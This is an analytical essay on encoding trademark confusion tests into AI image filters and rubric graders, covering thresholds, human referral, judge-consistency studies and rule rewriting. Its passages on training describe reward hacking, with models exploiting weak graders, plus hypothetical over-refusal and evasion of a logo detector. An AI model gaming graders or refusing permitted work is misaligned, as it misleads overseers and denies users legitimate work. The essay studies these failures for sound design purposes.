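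Using the total as a reward creates another difficulty. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several outputs for the same request and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The user is the same for every picture in the group. Let *a*(*x*) be the score for the factors that depend on the picture, mainly similarity, and *c*(*u*) the score for those that depend on the user, such as goods and intent. The difference between the totals for two pictures is

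[*a*(*x*₁) + *c*(*u*)] − [*a*(*x*₂) + *c*(*u*)] = *a*(*x*₁) − *a*(*x*₂).

The facts about the user cancel out, so the image model has the same incentive to remove the arrow for the teacher as for the marketplace seller. Although the grader considers eight factors, the result is roughly the same as unbranding.

Multiplying the two scores avoids this. Suppose *a* is 0.9 for a shoe with the arrow and 0.1 for one with plain sides, and *c* is 0.8 for the seller and 0.05 for the teacher. Removing the arrow lowers the seller's risk from 0.72 to 0.08, but the teacher's only from 0.045 to 0.005. If a plain shoe scores 0.2 lower for usefulness, the model will learn to remove the arrow for the seller and keep it for the teacher. It can learn this only if the prompt or system prompt distinguishes the two users.

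*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways of combining criteria. The explicit method scores each criterion separately and then combines the scores. In the implicit method, the grader reads all the criteria and gives a single overall score, which is closer to what a judge in court does but harder to check.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that simply adding up rubric scores can give very different responses the same reward. They borrow a method from educational testing that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate good responses from bad ones. A small language model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of tests than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

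Their method always treats meeting a criterion as a sign of higher quality. But a trademark factor's effect can vary from case to case. Similarity usually supports a finding of confusion, but in the Bad Spaniels case it helped buyers recognize the joke.

### When the grader can't tell

In the original Norvane example, the user asks for a shoe advertisement and the model adds the arrow. The grader can score similarity and strength at +1 each, but it has little information about the other six factors. If it gives each of them 0, the total is +2 and the filter blocks the picture for everyone, including the teacher. With complete information, the total could be anything from −4 to +8.

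The tree does no better. The marks are similar, the grader has no evidence of intent or actual confusion, and nothing shows that the products are unrelated. Because the mark is strong, the tree predicts that the owner wins. The program treats each missing fact as an answer. A filter based on this tree would flag every faithful drawing of a famous logo unless its input showed that the goods were unrelated.

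A developer could instead average over the possible users. Suppose that 30% of the people who send this request sell competing shoes, that 80% of their uses would infringe, and that 2% of everyone else's would. The probability of infringement is

*p* = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 25.4%.

In a tool built for schools, where perhaps 2% of users sell competing shoes, the same calculation puts the chance of infringement at 3.6%, about a seventh of the earlier figure for the same picture. The developer would need to estimate the share of users who sell competing shoes, for instance by checking where a sample of its pictures ended up.

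An unpublished advertisement can't have drawn complaints yet, so a score of −1 for actual confusion would count the lack of complaints as evidence that the advertisement won't confuse anyone. The grader should leave this factor out or score it using a forecast from a survey of similar pictures.

### Choosing the threshold

A total of +2 is not a probability. To convert it into one, the developer has to find out how often pictures with that total would infringe, which requires labeled examples from ordinary use. The developer can then apply the threshold from the first section. If *B* is the harm of blocking a lawful picture and *M* the harm of missing an infringing one, it should block when

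*p* > *B*/(*B* + *M*).

If a missed infringement is four times as harmful as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. The general tool should then block the Norvane picture, because its 25.4% is above the threshold, and the school tool should allow it. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and both tools should allow it.

Friendly's factors don't help to choose *B* and *M*, because they concern whether confusion is likely, not how bad it is to block a parody. The usual standard of proof in American civil cases does imply a ratio of one to one, because the owner wins if its case is more likely true than not, which treats the two errors as equally bad. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.2 will therefore block some pictures that a court would probably allow.

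There may be good reasons to do this, since a filter, unlike a court, has no process for hearing both sides or awarding damages later. But it is a policy decision, and the people affected by it disagree. Norvane would want a lower threshold than a cartoonist would. A developer could at least publish the ratio it uses so that people can debate it.

### Rules, standards and AI judges

A grader also has to apply the factors consistently. Posner and Saran (2026) tested this in *Judge AI* by giving GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The judges tended to favor a sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had.

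Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compares a rule with a standard. For an imaginary car accident, 61 federal judges had to choose between Kansas law, which capped the victim's damages, and Nebraska law, which didn't. Some applied a Wyoming rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others applied a South Dakota standard that favors the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The standard is a multi-factor test covering where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centered. The experiment's designers treated the state where both parties lived as the correct answer under the standard.

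| Decision-maker | Followed the law | Rule compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% | Followed the rule more often |
| GPT-5 | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Followed the rule more often |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Followed the rule more often |
| o4-mini | 79% | No significant difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Followed the rule more often |
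| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No significant difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always followed the standard, never the rule |

GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and newer models have since replaced it, so reliability on this kind of task is much less of an obstacle than it was with GPT-4o. But Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one right answer. The legal materials allowed a judge to depart from the law of the parties' home state, and some judges gave plausible reasons for doing so. GPT-5's 100% under the standard therefore shows that it was consistent, including in cases where the law may have permitted either answer.

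A model can also score well without applying the law. GPT-4.1 seems to have chosen the parties' home state whatever the law required, so it got every case under the standard right and every case under the rule wrong. Anyone who had tested it only on the standard would have thought it applied it perfectly. In the same way, a grader that answers "infringes" whenever it sees the forked arrow would get full marks on a test made up of marketplace sellers. A developer should test the grader on pairs of cases with the same picture and different users.

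Other experiments also found that models vary less than people. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice, while the human participants balanced the two. This suggests that a grader may give too much weight to whichever consideration its instructions emphasize, though weighing law against justice is a different task from weighing the trademark factors.

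In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. Such closeness is useful when the average is a reasonable target. A trademark case has no average answer between "infringes" and "does not infringe", so a consistent grader may make the same mistake every time.

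Some models are not even consistent. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models sometimes changed their answer when asked again who should win the same legal dispute, and some did so in up to half of the disputes. *LLMs in Court* reports that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's legal conclusions. Both studies used older models, but GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident doesn't show how stable it would be across thousands of trademark questions, because that test used eight versions of a single dispute.

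A grader's scores on the eight factors may also be rationalizations. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner said it is unclear whether the reasons models give motivate their decisions. A grader that scores all eight factors in one response could settle on a result and then score the remaining factors to fit it, as judges do. The developer can test for this by changing one fact, such as by making the buyers professional athletes instead of hurried shoppers. If the score for similarity changes too, the grader isn't judging the factors separately.

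### Training against the grader

A grader that works well as a check may work badly as a reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever earns a high score. Still, rubric rewards often improve models. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that they clearly outperformed rewards based on a simple rating scale. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller gain on 402 instruction-following prompts. The model's average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though its score on the training prompts began to fall after the third pass through the data.

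Higher scores don't always mean better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions and checked its grader against a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as satisfied and measured how many the whole panel rejected.

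| Grader used in training | Medicine: rejected by panel | Science: rejected by panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but far less often.

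Even when the panel applied the rubric itself, a high score could be misleading. On 85.8% of medical prompts, the panel using the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel isn't a perfect authority, but the reversal is large. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model had learned to write long answers that contained more false claims.

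A trademark rubric would mostly consist of penalties, so the model would be more likely to learn to leave things out. It could over-refuse by drawing plain shoes for everyone. It might also find details that satisfy the grader without preventing confusion. As with the unbranding detector, it could bend the forked arrow just enough to pass, or add "not affiliated with Norvane" in tiny letters under the sole.

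*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many examples, but a bias, such as giving disclaimers too much credit, always shifts scores in the same direction, so training can exploit it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on exploiting any one of them. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. The method is less promising for the trademark factors because similarity is the main one that the image model can control, so there would be little to learn from at steps that leave it out.

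A better safeguard would be to survey people about the trained model's pictures, using the test and control groups described earlier. If the grader's score has improved but just as many people think Norvane made the shoe, the model has only learned to satisfy the grader. The survey has to stay outside the training process, because the model could learn to exploit simulated buyers too.

### Asking, warning and referral

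So far the filter has had only two options, but it could also ask the user a question. In the general tool, where *p* is 25.4%, blocking is the cheaper choice and has an expected cost of 0.746, if one wrongful block costs 1 and a missed infringement costs 4. Suppose that a truthful answer would reveal whether the user sells competing shoes. The filter would block the sellers and allow everyone else, at an expected cost of

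0.3 × (0.2 × 1) + 0.7 × (0.02 × 4) = 0.116.

The answer is therefore worth up to 0.63 times as much as avoiding one wrongful block, which probably far outweighs the annoyance of one question. The benefit would be smaller if some answers were lies.

A warning is easier still, but many people will ignore it. It suits pictures just below the threshold, where the user may not know that the arrow belongs to somebody. The filter could also grade the risk. Katyal and Kesari describe commercial search tools, such as TrademarkNow and Markify, that score the risk of conflict with an existing mark. An image tool could tell the user that a picture closely resembles a famous shoe logo and that selling shoes with it would be risky. The teacher can safely ignore this warning, and an honest seller can ask for another design.

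Graded labels could help in training too, if the numbers come from surveys or a sample of real uses.

Finally, the filter can refer a picture to a person. Let *R* be the cost of a review, and suppose for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. Referral is the cheapest option when *R* is less than both the expected cost of allowing the picture, *pM*, and that of blocking it, (1 − *p*)*B*, so when

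*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*B*.

With *B* = 1, *M* = 4 and *R* = 0.3, the filter should allow pictures below 7.5%, block those above 70% and refer the rest. The Norvane picture, at 25.4%, would go to a reviewer, who could ask what the user sells. If *R* were above 0.8, referral would never be worthwhile.

Posner would want a person to handle close calls. In his lecture he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A large consumer service that made two million pictures a day and referred 1% of them, at five minutes each, would need more than 200 reviewers working eight-hour days. Referral is more practical for a company preparing an advertising campaign, because the company may need only a few dozen pictures and often has a lawyer to look at them.

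## Can a vague prohibition be made precise without changing what it forbids?

Sending close cases to a person is slow, so a developer may prefer to rewrite the prohibition until few remain. The developer could replace "likely to confuse buyers" with definitions, cutoffs and a list of exceptions. Legal theorists have argued for decades about how far such rewriting can go, and computer scientists have recently tried it on instructions for AI models.

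### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its wording leaves unclear whether it covers bicycles, airplanes or roller skates. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. New cases keep arising that share some features with familiar ones but lack others, so whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the resemblance is close enough.

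Definitions reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also consist of general words. Hart thought even a perfect language would leave a problem, since lawmakers have "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they may not have decided what they want until a case comes up. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet probably hasn't considered whether a child's electric toy car is worth a little noise. A drafter can fix the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, but only by deciding about the toy car "in the dark". According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart therefore considered open texture an advantage, because it lets people interpret rules reasonably in situations nobody foresaw.

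Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that he was attacking the idea that language alone determines them. Suppose a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. A magazine review that shows Norvane's forked arrow raises the same difficulty, because the arrow is the sign that the prohibition names, but no reader is likely to be confused.

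Hart thought rules work well where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs the rest. A law can forbid killing with a short list of exceptions because few circumstances change anyone's view of it. The instruction against unrequested watermarks is similar, since hardly anyone wants one. Using logos in general has no such dominant feature. For areas like this, Hart said a legislature can set a broad standard, such as a "fair rate", and leave an agency to write detailed rules for each industry. A developer could likewise write separate instructions for a marketplace tool and a school tool.

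### When precision pays

A precise rule may be possible but not worth writing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterward. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and to get advice about. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth writing when the law applies often.

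In a simple version of this comparison, a rule costs *F*_R to write and *a*_R each time someone applies it, and a standard costs *F*_S and *a*_S. The rule is cheaper over *n* applications when

*n* > (*F*_R − *F*_S)/(*a*_S − *a*_R).

Suppose a rule about logos costs $200,000 to write and test and one cent per picture to apply, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and ten cents per picture to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after two million pictures, which a large image service might produce in a day.

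This calculation leaves out mistakes. If the rule wrongly blocks one more picture in ten than the standard would, and each wrongful block costs the user $1, these extra mistakes cost an average of ten cents per picture, which is more than the nine cents the rule saves. The rule would then cost more than the standard, however many pictures there were.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The rule "No forked arrows on shoes" blocks reviews because it is too simple. A drafter could add exceptions for reviews, cartoons and secondhand shoes and still decide everything in advance. With enough exceptions, a rule might in principle match the standard in every case.

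### A directive for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that computers will make this degree of complexity manageable. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios", which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. For example, lawmakers could set a limit on road deaths, and each driver would receive a speed limit suited to the weather, the time of day and the driver. This would give drivers the certainty of a rule while keeping the flexibility of a standard. Weber (2023) describes a more ambitious forecast, the "legal singularity", in which anyone could enter the facts of a situation into an algorithm and learn how the law applies.

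Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts nearly the opposite effect from the same technology. If computers can predict how courts will apply a standard, its uncertainty is less of a disadvantage, and lawmakers have less reason to replace it. A shoe seller could consult a prediction without any change in the law. Mistakes would also be easier to correct, because a court can reject a bad prediction, whereas a mistaken micro-directive would itself be the law.

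Personal commands may also be incompatible with the rule of law, a concern that *The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) addresses. People can read a general rule, argue about it and check whether officials apply it equally. Two sellers who receive different commands about the same arrow would struggle to tell whether the system had treated them alike.

Trademark law raises further problems for micro-directives because it has no agreed target. Road deaths are easy to count, and lawmakers can choose a target for them. But courts haven't fixed a percentage of confused buyers, and some uses are lawful even if they confuse people.

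Acting on a forecast can also change the result, because a trademark directive can alter what buyers believe. Suppose the system predicts 12% confusion for unlicensed T-shirts with the forked arrow, and forbids them because its limit is 10%. Buyers then see the arrow only on licensed shirts, and come to assume that every such shirt has a license. A survey five years later finds 25% confusion, which seems to justify the ban. If the system had allowed the shirts, buyers might have got used to unofficial ones, and confusion might have fallen to 5%. Either policy would have looked correct afterward, so lawmakers couldn't use a better forecast to choose between them.

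Courts can create the same feedback, but they also issue new decisions as buyers change. If everyone obeyed the directives, few disputes would reach a court, and a system trained on rulings would gradually run out of recent ones.

### Measuring disagreement about an instruction

Micro-directives are still a forecast, but *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a small working system that rewrites vague instructions. The paper focuses on constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which a model judges responses against written principles. If different judges interpret a principle differently, the model being trained receives inconsistent feedback.

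How a model applies a rule can depend on how it interprets a single word, such as "harm". In one example, GPT-4 was told to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. During an imaginary epidemic, it kept a couple locked inside for their own safety, even after sixteen hours. It treated infection as a worse harm than imprisonment, though Asimov's laws include no rule for comparing the two.

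To measure disagreement, He and colleagues ask a panel of interpreters whether a response complies with a rule. If a fraction *p* answer yes, the disagreement is the entropy

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*D* is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. A panel of five that splits four to one has a *D* of 0.72.

The researchers turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into rules and had a panel of five open models apply them to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The panel disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule that responses must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. Most conversations probably had nothing to do with equality, so a judge could either excuse the response or fail it for leaving the subject out.

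He et al. first tried to reduce disagreement without changing the rules. They had all the models apply the same interpretive strategy, chosen from twelve adapted from methods judges use to read statutes. Under "Narrow", a model keeps to the rule's text, while under "Broad" it follows the rule's purpose. Under "Omitted Case", it doesn't add cases the rule leaves out, and under "Negative Implication", it treats a list as complete. They tested the strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the panel most.

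| The response must... | Average *D* with no strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
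| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Harmonization, Broad) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

Most strategies helped, but none was best for every rule, and considerable disagreement remained. Allowing fewer interpretations can increase entropy, contrary to what He et al. argue. If eleven of twelve interpreters agree, the entropy *D* is 0.41. If only the dissenter and one of the other eleven remain, it rises to 1.

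A shared strategy can also let the developer who picks it decide a case that the panel seems to decide. Under Narrow, a panel could unanimously allow a shoe with a three-pointed arrow because the instruction mentions only a forked one. Under Broad, the same panel could unanimously block it.

### Rewriting the rule

The researchers next kept the twelve strategies and changed the rules. They used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, as twelve interpreters, one for each strategy, and chose the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

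1. Collect conversations on which the interpreters are almost evenly split, with *D* at least 0.9.
2. Give a smaller model the rule and three of these conversations, and have it write ten revisions.
3. Keep the revision with the lowest average *D* on a separate set of difficult conversations.
4. Repeat for up to ten rounds, stopping when a round lowers the average by less than 0.01.

The other method uses reinforcement learning to train the smaller model to write revisions. Its reward is

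*r* = 0.8(1 − average *D*) + 0.2(1 − *E*),

where *E* measures how many characters changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term discourages the model from straying far from the original wording.

He and colleagues tested the revisions on 5,000 new conversations. The table paraphrases the best ones.

| Original rule | *D* | Revised rule | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Don't promote or condone them | 0.027 |
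| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | 0.345 | Don't infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

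Disagreement fell by between 72% and 95%, which is a large effect for such small changes in wording.

### Does the revised rule forbid the same things?

A strict judge could fail a response that contains only a soup recipe under the original rule about torture, because the recipe doesn't oppose torture, but practically everyone would pass it under the revised rule. The interpreters agree more because the revision removed a duty to speak out and left only a duty not to approve. The revisions about privacy and freedom also replace a duty to respect something with a ban on violating it.

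Entropy can't detect this kind of change, because it is zero whether everyone passes a response or everyone fails it. A rule that every response must contain at least one word would get a perfect score. Counting changed characters doesn't help much either, because adding "not" after "must" changes four characters, including the space, and reverses the rule.

He and colleagues asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. A majority thought the simpler method had preserved the meaning of only one rule in five. It had turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". A majority accepted all five of the reinforcement learning method's revisions in the table, but the scores imply that one or two of the seven thought the torture rule had changed significantly. All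 seven accepted a different revision, which kept the duty to condemn torture. The researchers say that people should review the final wording, because the method doesn't guarantee that it matches what the rule's author intended.

The result also depends on the makeup of the panel. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule, with a *D* of 0.81, but *D* was only about 0.03 when Qwen2.5-32B applied the twelve strategies to it. The torture rule produced some of the most disagreement among the twelve strategies, yet the five models were unanimous on it in 76% of conversations. A revision that makes one model's twelve readings agree may therefore still divide other models, and judges too.

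A better test would check whether the revised rule gives the same answers in cases where interpreters already agreed. Suppose a panel considers 100 uses of Norvane's arrow under the instruction about confusing buyers. The panel agrees that 10 infringe and 50 are lawful, and splits on the other 40. The developer changes the instruction to "no forked arrows on shoes", and all disagreement disappears. But the new instruction blocks 25 of the 50 lawful uses, including reviews and slides, so it reverses 25 of the 60 agreed answers, or 42%.

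The 40 divided cases had no agreed answer to preserve, so any precise wording has to settle them one way or the other. A developer can hope to keep the clear cases unchanged, but has to make new decisions about the rest.

### Mathematical substitutes

Some researchers replace the legal test with a mathematical one. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a definition for copyright called near access-freeness. Copyright infringement requires copying, and a person who never had access to a work can't have copied it. They therefore compare a model with a "safe" model trained without the work. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free for a prompt *x* if, for every output *y* and every protected work,

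*p*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^*k* × safe(*y*|*x*).

If the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a close copy and *k* is 3, the real model's chance is at most eight in a billion.

They also showed how to build such a model. The developer divides the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one part, and trains models *q*₁ and *q*₂ on the two parts. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, divided by a number *Z* that makes the total equal 1:

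*p*(*y*|*x*) = min(*q*₁(*y*|*x*), *q*₂(*y*|*x*))/*Z*.

For any protected work, one of the two models was not trained on it, and *p* is at most that model's probability divided by *Z*. The guarantee therefore holds with *k* = log₂(1/*Z*). If the two models overlap by half, *Z* is 0.5 and *k* is 1.

This proves that access to a work can raise the chance of reproducing it by only a limited amount. Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues objected in *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* that copying isn't the same as infringement. Copyright law lets people copy facts and ideas, and fair use permits some copying of protected expression, so the definition can rule out lawful outputs. It can also miss unlawful ones, because the protected part of a work may appear in other works the safe model was trained on.

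Near access-freeness fits trademark law even less well. A seller who has never seen Norvane's arrow may still draw one and confuse buyers. A famous logo also appears in thousands of training pictures, so both halves of the data would contain it. If both models put the arrow on 60% of running shoes, taking the smaller of their two probabilities wouldn't remove it.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Charting the Parrot's Song*, compare whole sets of works. They convert each work into a list of numbers that represents its content, and use a function *k* to measure the similarity of any two works. For a set of AI works *X* and a set of human works *Y*, the distance between them is

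MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

The distance between two sets of works is large when works resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. To find out whether a distance could be due to chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the works between the two sets and recalculates it. The test could distinguish AI art from human art using 7 to 10 samples of each, although people told them apart only 58% of the time. Mukherjee and Chang's 2026 paper extended the method to patent abstracts and newer image models.

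They interpret the result as evidence that AI models mostly don't reproduce their training data. But a model that only reproduced the same ten paintings would also differ from human art as a whole, so it would pass as distinct. The test can also miss occasional copies. If one picture in a thousand contained Norvane's arrow, that picture could infringe even if the set as a whole differed clearly from human work.

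The word "distinctiveness" is also confusing, because an ordinary word such as "Apple" can be distinctive in trademark law. Comparing sets of words or pictures can't measure this kind of distinctiveness without information about the goods and the buyers.

### Four sources of fuzziness

A prohibition can have unclear edges for several reasons, and better drafting helps with only some of them.

| Source | Example | What drafting can do |
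|---|---|---|
| Vague words | Is a three-pointed arrow "similar" to a forked one? | Reduce it, with definitions and examples |
| Disagreement among deciders | Two judges read the same survey and reach different conclusions | Reduce it partly, by prescribing a method |
| Missing facts | The picture doesn't show what the user sells | Require someone to ask, or say what to assume |
| Contested values | How many blocked parodies are worth one misled buyer? | Record a choice that somebody has made |

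Drafting helps most with vague words, although new cases will eventually test any definition. It can also reduce disagreement among deciders, as the interpretive strategies did, but people can still apply the same list of factors differently.

Rewriting an instruction can't reveal what a user sells. A drafter can remove the need for that fact by making the instruction depend only on the picture, but that changes which uses the instruction forbids. The panels in the study by He and colleagues always saw the whole prompt and response, so their method wasn't designed to detect disagreement caused by facts outside the conversation.

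A developer can find the source of a disagreement by changing one thing at a time. If reviewers disagree about the Norvane advertisement, the developer can first tell them what the user sells. If they then agree, the problem was a missing fact. If they don't, the developer can define "similar" and ask again. The developer should also ask each reviewer to estimate the probability of infringement separately from deciding whether to block. Two reviewers may both estimate 25% but disagree about blocking the picture because one worries more about wrongful blocks, and a clearer definition of confusion wouldn't resolve that disagreement.
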